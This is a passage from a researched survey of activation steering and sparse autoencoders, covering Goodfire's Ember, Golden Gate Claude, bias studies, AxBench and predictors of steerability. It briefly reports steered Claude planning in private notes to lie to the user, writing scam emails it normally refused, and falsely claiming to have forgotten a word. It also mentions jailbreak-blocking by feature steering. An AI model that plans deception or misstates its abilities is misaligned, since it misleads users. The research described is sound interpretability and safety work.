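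Conditional activation steering, introduced in September 2024, applies a vector only if the input meets a condition. In its simplest form, the operator needs two directions, one to detect the condition and one to change the behaviour:

h′ = h + c · v if u · h > θ, and otherwise h′ = h

Here u is the direction for the condition, θ is a threshold, and v and c are the usual steering vector and coefficient. Suppose that the first number in an activation tracks whether a request is about weapons and the second tracks refusal. Then u is (1, 0), and the operator might choose θ = 3, v = (0, 4) and c = 2:

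- A request about building a weapon gives the activation (5, 2). Its reading along u is 5, which exceeds the threshold, so the activation becomes (5, 10) and the model is pushed to refuse.
- A request for a recipe gives (1, 2). Its reading is 1, so nothing changes.

Ordinary program code handles the condition, so this method can apply the kind of conditional rule that the GPT-2-XL team failed to put into a vector. However, it depends on the detector's accuracy. In a conditional system, a false alarm like the one from Zou and colleagues' immorality detector would cause an unjustified refusal. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous requests through.

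### Goodfire's hosted steering

Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, tried to sell steering as a service. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024), it argued that fine-tuning takes skill, time, money and a carefully chosen dataset, and that the model often learns accidental patterns from the data. Its customers had said they preferred to change prompts quickly and move to newer models as they came out. Goodfire promised that changing a feature would be as easy as trying a new prompt, which put steering in direct competition with prompting.

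Goodfire released its product, Ember, on 23 December 2024 and described it as the first hosted API for looking inside models. It supported two open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Quickstart* shows how customers installed a Python package, obtained a key, searched for relevant features and edited them to create a variant of the model, which they could save and reload. The features came from sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had trained.

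Ember offered three main uses:

- **Changing behaviour.** Finding the right features and strengths in a model as large as the 70-billion-weight Llama was difficult, so Goodfire added Auto Steer, which suggested both from a short description.
- **Blocking jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Ember could look for signs of one and turn up the model's refusal feature only when it found them. Goodfire claimed that this made a model drastically more resistant without affecting its performance, speed or cost.
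- **Classifying text.** Goodfire built a decision tree, a classifier that asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, from three features such as "business expansion". It judged the sentiment of financial text with 75 percent accuracy.

Hosting the model also let Goodfire restrict how people used it. *Our Approach to Safety* explains that the company removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and filtered the model's inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Nobody can enforce such restrictions on people who run repeng or llama.cpp on their own computers.

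Goodfire named Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, as an early user, along with Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In January 2025 Goodfire released the autoencoders behind the service for free, as *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes, so others could do much of the same work on their own computers. In April the company announced that it had raised $50 million. At the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, Goodfire's Mark Bissell demonstrated how to inspect a Llama model's failure to keep something confidential and then change that behaviour by steering a feature. According to the summary by AI Engineer, the event's organizer, the demonstration showed a fix for one particular failure but fell short of the guarantees that programmers expect from conventional software.

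Goodfire deprecated Ember's interface and API in February 2026, a little over a year after launching them. *Goodfire*, a third-party profile by API Evangelist, reports that the company is moving its interpretability work into a platform called Silico, which covers language models, life sciences and other fields. Goodfire had already announced on its website a partnership in materials science in July 2025 and one in genomic medicine that September.

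The company still works on steering. In the podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Bissell and his colleague Myra Deng demonstrated steering live on a model with a trillion weights. Of the applications they discussed, the closest to everyday use were probes and safety filters, which read activations instead of changing them.

Goodfire's research in 2026 has also included steering along curved paths instead of straight lines. This might help with concepts such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle, and halfway along, the activation is only about 22 percent of the radius from the centre, far from where the model places any day. A path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. However, a single vector can't describe the whole curved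 path, so the operator has to find the shape before steering along it.

### From demonstrations to everyday service

Ember, repeng and vLLM Hook are developer tools, and Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration. None of them is a widely used commercial service that routinely steers its model for ordinary customers. Hobbyists regularly use steering, but privately, on open-weight models.

These examples do not rule out steering inside the large commercial chatbots in 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can alter every activation in their own models without outside tools. A customer who sees only text cannot tell a steered model from a fine-tuned or carefully prompted one. A company could also have built a fixed steering vector into the weights. Strong evidence would have to come from the developers, in a technical report, published serving code or an account by the engineers who run the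 service.

The available tools help explain why a company might decide against steering. A company that rents a closed model can steer it only if the provider sells that option. Ember, which sold steering for open-weight Llama models, lasted 14 months. Companies can also run an open-weight model themselves, but they must then work within the limits of their serving engine.

Someone then has to tune the steering. Vogel's honesty vector worked at a coefficient of 2 but produced nonsense at 3, and a negative coefficient may need to be a different size from a positive one to have the same effect. Goodfire built Auto Steer because choosing features and strengths was hard even with a searchable catalogue of features. Hobbyists publish separate vector files for each model because a vector made for one generally does not work on another. A company that moves to a newer model has to remake its vectors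 and search again for layers and coefficients, though it can often keep most of its prompts.

Prompting also makes mistakes easier to correct, because anyone in the company can read an instruction and rewrite it. Steering vectors can't be read that way, and their side effects, like the emotional talk that came with Vogel's self-awareness vector, appear only in testing. Steering is more attractive where users have an incentive to argue the model out of its instructions, as with the dealership chatbot, or where someone wants a slider, as the fiction writers did.

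## Sparse autoencoders: the centrally funded route to steering

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, supplied the features for Ember and Neuronpedia. They are expensive to train, and the best-known large ones came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies mainly wanted to understand their models, and used steering to check what they had found.

### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE is a small network that works on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder reads an activation and gives every feature a value, which is zero for most of them. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding up the results:

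fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b₀ + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version, fᵢ is the value of feature i, eᵢ holds the weights that detect it, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ and b₀ are learned constants. If every direction has length 1, training tries to make this number small:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) multiplied each feature's value by the length of its direction, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

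Suppose the activation is (3, 4), λ is 1, b₀ is zero, and the SAE has learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8):

- Values of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild the activation exactly, for a loss of 7.
- A value of 5 on the third direction also rebuilds it exactly, for a loss of 5.
- A value of 4.5 on the third direction gives (2.7, 3.6). The error is 0.25 and the charge is 4.5, for a loss of 4.75.

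The penalty therefore favors using one feature over two, as intended, but it also makes that feature's value too small. Templeton and colleagues think this shrinkage does significant harm, and the other laboratories avoided it in different ways. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) gave each feature a threshold in *Gemma Scope* and penalized the number of active features, so a value of 5 adds no more to the penalty than a value of 4.5.

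Large SAEs also waste much of their capacity on dead features, which stop responding to any input. In Anthropic's largest SAE, about 65 percent of the 34 million features were dead. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced this to 7 percent of 16 million, partly by adding a training term that makes dead features reconstruct the error the live ones leave. By these figures, OpenAI's SAE had about 15 million live features, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's, which was twice the size.

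SAEs are trained without labels, so a person or another model has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. One of Anthropic's features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

### Steering by fixing one feature

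To steer with a feature, the operator fixes its value at some number c, which Anthropic calls clamping. If the rest of the activation stays as it was, this gives

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

In the example, setting the third feature to 10 adds 5 · (0.6, 0.8) and turns (3, 4) into (6, 8). If the feature were inactive, the same setting would add 10 · (0.6, 0.8). Clamping is thus activation addition with a vector from the SAE's list, where the amount added depends on how active the feature already was.

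Templeton and colleagues gave their settings as multiples of the highest value a feature normally reached:

| Feature | Setting | What Claude 3 Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | Described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times | Invented an error message for working code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | Gave the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug |
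| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a request for $1,000,000, which it normally refused to do |
| Secrecy | 5 times | Planned, in its private notes, to lie to the user |
| AI assistant | −2 times | Called itself a person |

These examples were hand-picked, like those in the GPT-2-XL post, and were meant to test the feature labels. If a feature stands for errors in code, turning it up in correct code should make the model respond as if the code contained an error. Templeton and colleagues were not trying to improve steering for its own sake, and they did not rigorously compare their features with other steering methods.

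### Golden Gate Claude

Later in the week of the paper's release in May 2024, Anthropic let visitors to claude.ai click a bridge icon and talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. The demonstration lasted 24 hours. Anthropic's post about it, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical answers. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird" and reported that its first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate".

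Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it, and described the intervention as "precise" and "surgical". Those words fit the change, which affected a single feature, but the behaviour was much less precise. The bridge turned up in replies to most queries, whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration was publicity that a forum post with a notebook could not match, because anyone with a browser could see steering work on a commercial model. It did not show whether a gentler setting would be useful.

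### The study of social bias

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), by a team of 16, tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, all from the SAE with 34 million features. This time the researchers added a constant along each feature's direction, as in ordinary activation steering, at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and a set of medical questions, and bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias. For politics, they used multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

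For all 29 features, strengths between −5 and 5 left the model's general ability mostly intact, and accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. Within it, some features worked as their labels suggested. Turning up the feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, and a feature for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47 percent. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age bias score by 17 percent, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark.

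Other results were harder to explain:

- A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias by 10 percent as the strength went from −5 to 5. It increased age bias by 13 percent, although it doesn't necessarily respond to texts about age at all.
- The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent. The feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9 percent.

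The team's explanation is that a label describes the texts in which a feature is active, and the feature may not have a matching effect on what the model writes. The labels also came from an automatic process that captures a text's topic but not whether the text is for or against something. Another possible cause is that the steering applied to the user's question as well as the reply, so it may have changed how the model understood what it was reading.

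Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. In a small side experiment, prompting produced the intended changes about as well, with comparable side effects. The study did not test steering vectors made from contrast pairs, so its results don't show whether the SAE was worth training for this purpose. It covered 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice tests, with just ten sampled answers per question.

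### The scale of the laboratory programmes

Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with a second release for its next family of open-weight models, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe. The four main efforts compare as follows:

| Programme | Published | Language model | Where the SAEs read it | Features | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | The middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million in three SAEs | 26 |
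| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million in the largest SAE | 9 |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2, in three sizes | Every layer of the two smaller models, three layers of the largest | More than 30 million across over 400 SAEs | 10 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, in five sizes | Every layer | From 16,000 to 1 million per SAE | 6 |

Gao and colleagues trained OpenAI's largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes) and used more than 20 percent as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. They kept the activations on disk because storing them for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than recomputing them with Gemma once.

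Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some of its plots, for reasons of safety and competition, so outsiders can't compare its spending with Google's. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computation. That figure measures how much the SAE loses, not the cost of training it. Anthropic's SAEs also lost information, leaving up to 35 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained.

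Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, training one SAE on 8 billion activations takes roughly 24 hours. Panickssery's group needed about five minutes on one graphics processor for a steering vector. But the SAE takes less compute per direction, at about five seconds of one chip's time for each feature. That estimate does not account for running Gemma, storage, trial runs, or features that overlap or turn out to be useless. It also assumes that all 131,000 features are wanted.

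### Paying for answers to questions nobody asked

A researcher who makes a contrast pair has already decided what to look for, but an SAE is trained without a target concept. Its training has to cover everything the model represents at a given layer, which makes it expensive. Templeton and colleagues argue that the expense is justified because it comes only once. After that, finding the right feature for a new purpose usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas each new steering vector could need its own set of examples.

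They also point out that an SAE can find concepts that nobody would have thought to test. They once asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a model of this kind can't forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before this reply, and clamping it to twice its highest value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't really forget it. Someone working with contrast pairs would probably have started with honesty. That would also have worked, since clamping a feature for openness and honesty produced a truthful answer too, but it would not have revealed anything about conflict.

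Templeton and colleagues also use the Othello network to argue for SAEs, since an SAE would not have started by looking for black and white stones. But an SAE might have missed the board altogether, because a 2024 forum post they also cite reported that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network.

A serious weakness of steering with SAEs is that nobody can amplify a feature the SAE failed to learn. The rarer a concept is, the larger the SAE has to be to learn a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues think their 34 million features may be orders of magnitude short of the total. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

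Templeton and colleagues did compare features directly with contrast pairs, using the same few examples that had led them to each feature. They subtracted the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones and steered with the difference. In most cases this failed to change Claude's behaviour as expected, even where the feature succeeded. The result favours SAEs only when examples are scarce, since contrastive activation addition uses hundreds of pairs. The researchers say their result doesn't show that such methods are useless.

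### Small beginnings

SAEs also started outside large, well-funded teams. The underlying method, dictionary learning, goes back to a paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used it to model how neurons might represent natural images. Gabriel Goh explored similar ideas for neural networks in a 2016 essay, and a group led by Zeyu Yun applied dictionary learning to transformers in 2021.

In the autumn of 2023, two groups showed almost simultaneously that SAEs could extract understandable features from language models, which set off the current wave of work. One was Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors, who worked outside the large laboratories. The other was a team of 25 at Anthropic, which used a one-layer transformer. Hobbyists and independent researchers then worked on SAEs in the forum where activation addition had appeared, and Joseph Bloom published a free set of them there for every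 layer of GPT-2-small.

Sparse autoencoders then developed differently from steering vectors, because the next question was whether the method would work on a large model, and only organizations with large models and a lot of computing power could answer it. Some of the earlier researchers continued the work at these organizations. Cunningham and Monte MacDiarmid, who had written code for the GPT-2-XL experiments, are among the 26 names on Anthropic's paper, and Goh is one of the nine on OpenAI's.

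Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because training costs had limited SAE research outside industry. They put the weights online for anyone to use and set up a demonstration on Neuronpedia. University groups and hobbyists could then steer with features they could not have afforded to find themselves, but only on the models Google had chosen.

### Cutting back

In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. About a year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The team had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data, and found that they did worse than linear probes, which also need far less compute.

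Other tests supported this finding. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined several tasks for which SAEs had seemed promising, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler tools. The two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. SAEs also did poorly in a 2025 benchmark of steering methods.

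Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs after the cutback. Its *Gemma Scope 2*, a page on Neuronpedia, presented a new set in December 2025, though its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had by then deprioritized fundamental research on such tools. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited" about designing new kinds of SAE and more interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and trace a model's computations. They also list comparing steering vectors with SAE features as an open problem, 18 months after Golden Gate Claude.

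In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate what a model's feed-forward parts compute across several layers. They are meant for tracing how one feature leads to another, which is further from steering. Gemma Scope 2 includes some for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

### Using both together

A steering vector and an SAE feature are both directions in the same space, so researchers can use one to examine or improve the other. Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tried this in the spring of 2024 on the forum team's vectors. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that they used SAEs for GPT-2-XL to break the anger and wedding vectors down into features. A single anger feature steered better overall than the original anger vector. The method worked less well on the wedding vectors, where only part of the content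 made sense.

Breaking a steering vector into features could in principle remove the unintended content that contrast pairs add to it. In the worked example for contrastive activation addition, a single question gave the vector (4, 2), with 4 units of the letter A and 2 of consent. With one feature for the letter and another for consent, an operator could delete the first and steer with (0, 2), without a second question to cancel the letter. McDougall and colleagues still list this kind of cleaning as an open question.

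The SAE encoder's formula never gives a feature a negative value, because a text can't contain less than none of a concept. But a steering vector is a difference between activations, so "Love" minus "Hate" should contain a negative amount of hate. An SAE that encodes this vector like an ordinary activation can't represent that negative amount.

Anthropic's bias study suggests a further problem, which is that knowing a vector's contents may not be enough to predict what it does. Another combined method therefore chooses the vector by its measured effects on SAE features:

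1. Add many trial vectors to the model, one at a time, and let it write.
2. Use an SAE to record how much each feature's value changes in the steered text.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts these changes from the vector.
4. Pick the vector that should raise the wanted feature while disturbing the others as little as possible.

Suppose one trial vector raises a feature for weddings by 4 and an unrelated feature for shopping by 2, while another raises weddings by 1 and shopping by 2. If the effects add up, the first vector minus the second raises weddings by 3 and leaves shopping unchanged. The effects may not add up at high strengths, where steered models start to break down, and the procedure can't detect side effects for which the SAE has no feature. It also needs an SAE trained for the model, so for most people it is practical only on models such as Gemma and Llama, for which a company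 has already released one for free.

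## Tests of steering against prompting and fine-tuning

By mid-2024 people could get a steering vector from contrast pairs or from a sparse autoencoder. Most of the evidence that such vectors worked consisted of hand-picked examples and averages, which can hide failures. If a vector makes the wanted answer much more likely on 70 questions and less likely on the other 30, the average still rises, even though the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on those 30.

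### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues, based mainly at University College London, published *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* in July 2024, seven months after contrastive activation addition (CAA) appeared. They looked at the results question by question. They applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, where Panickssery and colleagues had used seven. Most of the sets came from the same Anthropic collection and covered personality, political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour. They steered the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and the larger Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

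For each question, they subtracted the logit of the unwanted answer from the logit of the wanted one. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They did this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope is the question's steerability. For example, if the difference is −1 at a coefficient of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at 1, the steerability is 1.5. A slope of zero means that the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model toward the unwanted answer.

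Slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half of the questions had a negative slope. For some behaviours, such as corrigibility, most questions clustered around one high value. For others, such as preferring a small reward now to a bigger one later, the questions formed two clusters that were far apart.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues followed Panickssery's advice to randomize which letter goes with which answer, but their vectors still worked better when the wanted answer was a particular letter, and often better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". For instance, the corrigibility vector pushed more effectively towards B, and the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model pushed more effectively towards A. Randomizing keeps the letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally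 well to the vector whichever letter or word is the wanted answer. The format explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 of these behaviours with the same Llama 2 model. The vector lowered the score of the wanted answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 percent for the best behaviour to 50 percent for the worst. These figures include tiny changes, so a vector with no systematic effect would also reach about 50 percent. The worst vectors therefore seem more likely to have no useful effect than to reliably reverse the behaviour.

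The same group tried to fix this with better training examples. They compared seven ways of writing the contrast prompts, which varied in whether they included an explicit instruction, five worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven gave vectors that helped on average, and none was clearly the best. Vectors built from the same questions often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Several different directions can apparently produce similar behaviour, which makes it harder to believe that a trait has a single direction.

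### When the prompt changes

People usually build a steering vector from one kind of prompt and use it with others. To test this practice, Tan and colleagues added text encouraging or discouraging each behaviour to the system prompt or the user's message. They then applied vectors built in one setting to another and compared how the behaviours ranked, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

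The correlation between the original setting and the changed ones was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. A vector that worked in the original setting therefore usually worked in the others, though somewhat less well on average, and the loss was larger for Qwen. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the set of questions rather than the model.

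They also found that vectors carried over better between two prompts if the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The correlations were modest, at 0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen, but they suggest that a vector is less likely to carry over when it makes a model do something it doesn't normally do, which is why people steer models in the first place.

### AxBench: the same task for every method

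A steering vector can work reliably and still be less effective than a sentence in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first large comparison of steering, prompting and fine-tuning on free text. The group worked mainly at Stanford, and some of them had earlier developed ways of fine-tuning a model's representations. They included their own new steering method, ReFT-r1, in the comparison.

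AxBench tested two of Google's Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, at two layers each. For each of the four combinations of model and layer, it drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost under a cent.

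The benchmark covers two tasks. In detection, a method must tell whether a text contains the concept. In steering, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its reply. Wu and colleagues scored steering as follows:

1. The steered model answers ten instructions from a standard set, at 14 different strengths.
2. A language model acts as judge and gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f).
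3. The harmonic mean combines the three scores.
4. Half of the instructions serve to choose the best strength, and the other half give the reported result.

The formula is

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and the score is zero if any of the three parts is zero. Suppose that the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the instruction asks how to boil an egg. Three replies might do as follows:

| Reply | c | i | f | Ordinary average | Score |
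|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent praise of the bridge, no egg | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good recipe, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A good recipe with a clumsy mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

The third reply scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and the average over all three is 0.5, so a method earns points only when it does all three things in the same reply. This matters for steering because, as Wu and colleagues found, every steering method followed instructions less well as its strength increased.

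These are the main results, averaged over the four settings. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
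| ReFT-r1, one vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

To test prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction, such as one to always mention the concept, and put it before the request. Prompting's lead grew with model size. It averaged 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference in means scored 0.24 on both.

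Difference in means scored highest at detection, but the test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The probe's direction separated texts very well but did almost nothing as a steering vector, the same pattern that Li's group at Harvard and Zou and colleagues had found in 2023. Better detection did not improve steering for SAEs either. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

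Several choices in the design affect how far the results reach:

- **The task.** Adding a topic to a reply is a different job from making a model less sycophantic, and prompts may be especially good at it.
- **The labels.** Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions often name a word rather than an idea. Wu and colleagues accept that this accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor showing.
- **The averages.** The difference in means used every token of responses to unrelated instructions. CAA takes both sides of a pair from the same question, which removes more of the unwanted content, so the benchmark may understate what a carefully built vector can do.

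None of these seems large enough to account for a gap of 0.24 to 0.89, at least on this task.

### The attempt on Gemini

Turner's attempt to improve Google's Gemini by steering failed for a related reason. He and Mark Kurzeja, working at Google DeepMind, hoped a truthfulness vector would make Gemini more accurate in general, with far less data than fine-tuning needs. They published an account of the work in 2025.

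Differences in means had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that they didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team turned to a method from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), which they called BiDPO, for bidirectional direct preference optimization. It starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one not, and adjusts a vector by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. For each pair it computes

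Δ = ln [ p′(good) / p(good) ] − ln [ p′(bad) / p(bad) ]

loss = −ln σ(d · β · Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of an answer without the vector, and p′ is the probability with it. The number d is positive when training adds the vector and negative when it subtracts it, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. If adding the vector raises the probability of the good answer from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of the bad one from 0.4 to 0.2, then Δ = ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = ln 3. With d and β both 1, σ is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29, compared with 0.69 for a vector that changes nothing. When d is −1, training adjusts the same vector so that subtracting it makes the bad answer more likely.

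The team trained steering vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and added them to the residual stream at one layer. In the first tests on Gemini 1.5, vectors tuned to leave general ability mostly intact gained about 11 percentage points. Training for a single step on one question gained more than 10. One group inside Google that wanted to use the model strongly preferred the steered version to one with a system prompt.

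Then Google updated Gemini 1.5. The gains on TruthfulQA, in percentage points over the plain model, changed like this:

| Method | Original Gemini 1.5 | Updated Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 16 | 17.6 |
| 256 worked examples in the prompt | 4 | 20 |
| LoRA | 17.8 | At least 20 |

The vector did about as well as before, but the updated model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. Adding the vector to LoRA no longer helped, steering slightly worsened free-form answers, and the group inside Google now strongly preferred the system prompt. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and called the result "largely negative". They thought they could have saved a lot of time by noticing sooner that the original Gemini 1.5 was unusually poor at learning from examples.

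They also found flaws in their evidence. The vector had raised one score from 25 to 56 percent on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up answers, but the data had the correct answer reversed for every question. Both HaluEval and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA were also of poor quality, so the vector might have captured patterns in the questions rather than anything about truth. These flaws weaken the early successes more than the final conclusion, since prompting did best on the same flawed test.

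### Predicting which vectors will work

If steering works for some behaviours and not others, it would help to know which before relying on a vector. Two research groups looked for warning signs in the activations used to compute it.

Braun and colleagues linked more reliable steering to agreement among the contrast pairs, meaning that their activation differences point in similar directions. In the small example of friendly and unfriendly texts, the two differences were (3, −1) and (3, 3), and their average was (3, 1). Their cosine similarities to the average are 0.80 and 0.89, so both point roughly the same way as the steering vector. Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the steering vector instead of overlapping.

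Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, published a wider test in September 2026. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions on personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here v is the difference in means, and V₊ and V₋ measure how widely the activations on each side scatter around their own average. To find V₊, you average the squared distance of each point from the centre of its group. In the small example:

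- The friendly activations are (4, 1) and (6, 3), around an average of (5, 2). Each has a squared distance of 2 from it, so V₊ = 2. The unfriendly ones also give 2.
- The vector is (3, 1), so |v|² = 10 and the ratio is 10 / (2 + 2) = 2.5.
- Now replace the friendly activations with (2, −1) and (8, 5). Their average is still (5, 2), so the steering vector is the same, but V₊ is now 18 and the ratio falls to 10 / 20 = 0.5.

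Researchers can't distinguish these two cases from the vector alone, but they can quickly calculate the ratio once they have collected the activations. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across all models, questions and layers, so it accounted for about 58 percent of the variation. For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai allowed for differences between the sets of questions, so the ratio may also help people choose a layer.

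To find out why the ratio predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one known "true" direction and a few random ones, then computed a difference in means from them. The ratio closely tracked how well the resulting vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was only weakly related to the number of other directions and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that steering works to the extent that the difference in means recovers the behaviour's true direction.

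That explanation assumes that a real direction exists, as it does in the simulation by construction. Braun's thesis proposes instead that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour. If a vector fails because its direction is slightly off, better data or a cleaner estimate could fix it, but neither will help if the behaviour has no single direction.

In the thesis, about 150 contrast pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as 500 pairs for most behaviours, and the vectors for steerable behaviours settled fastest. Braun used 250 pairs and still got unreliable vectors, so a shortage of examples wasn't the main problem. Pairs that share unwanted content would still give the wrong direction however many there were, so the thesis result is consistent with both explanations.

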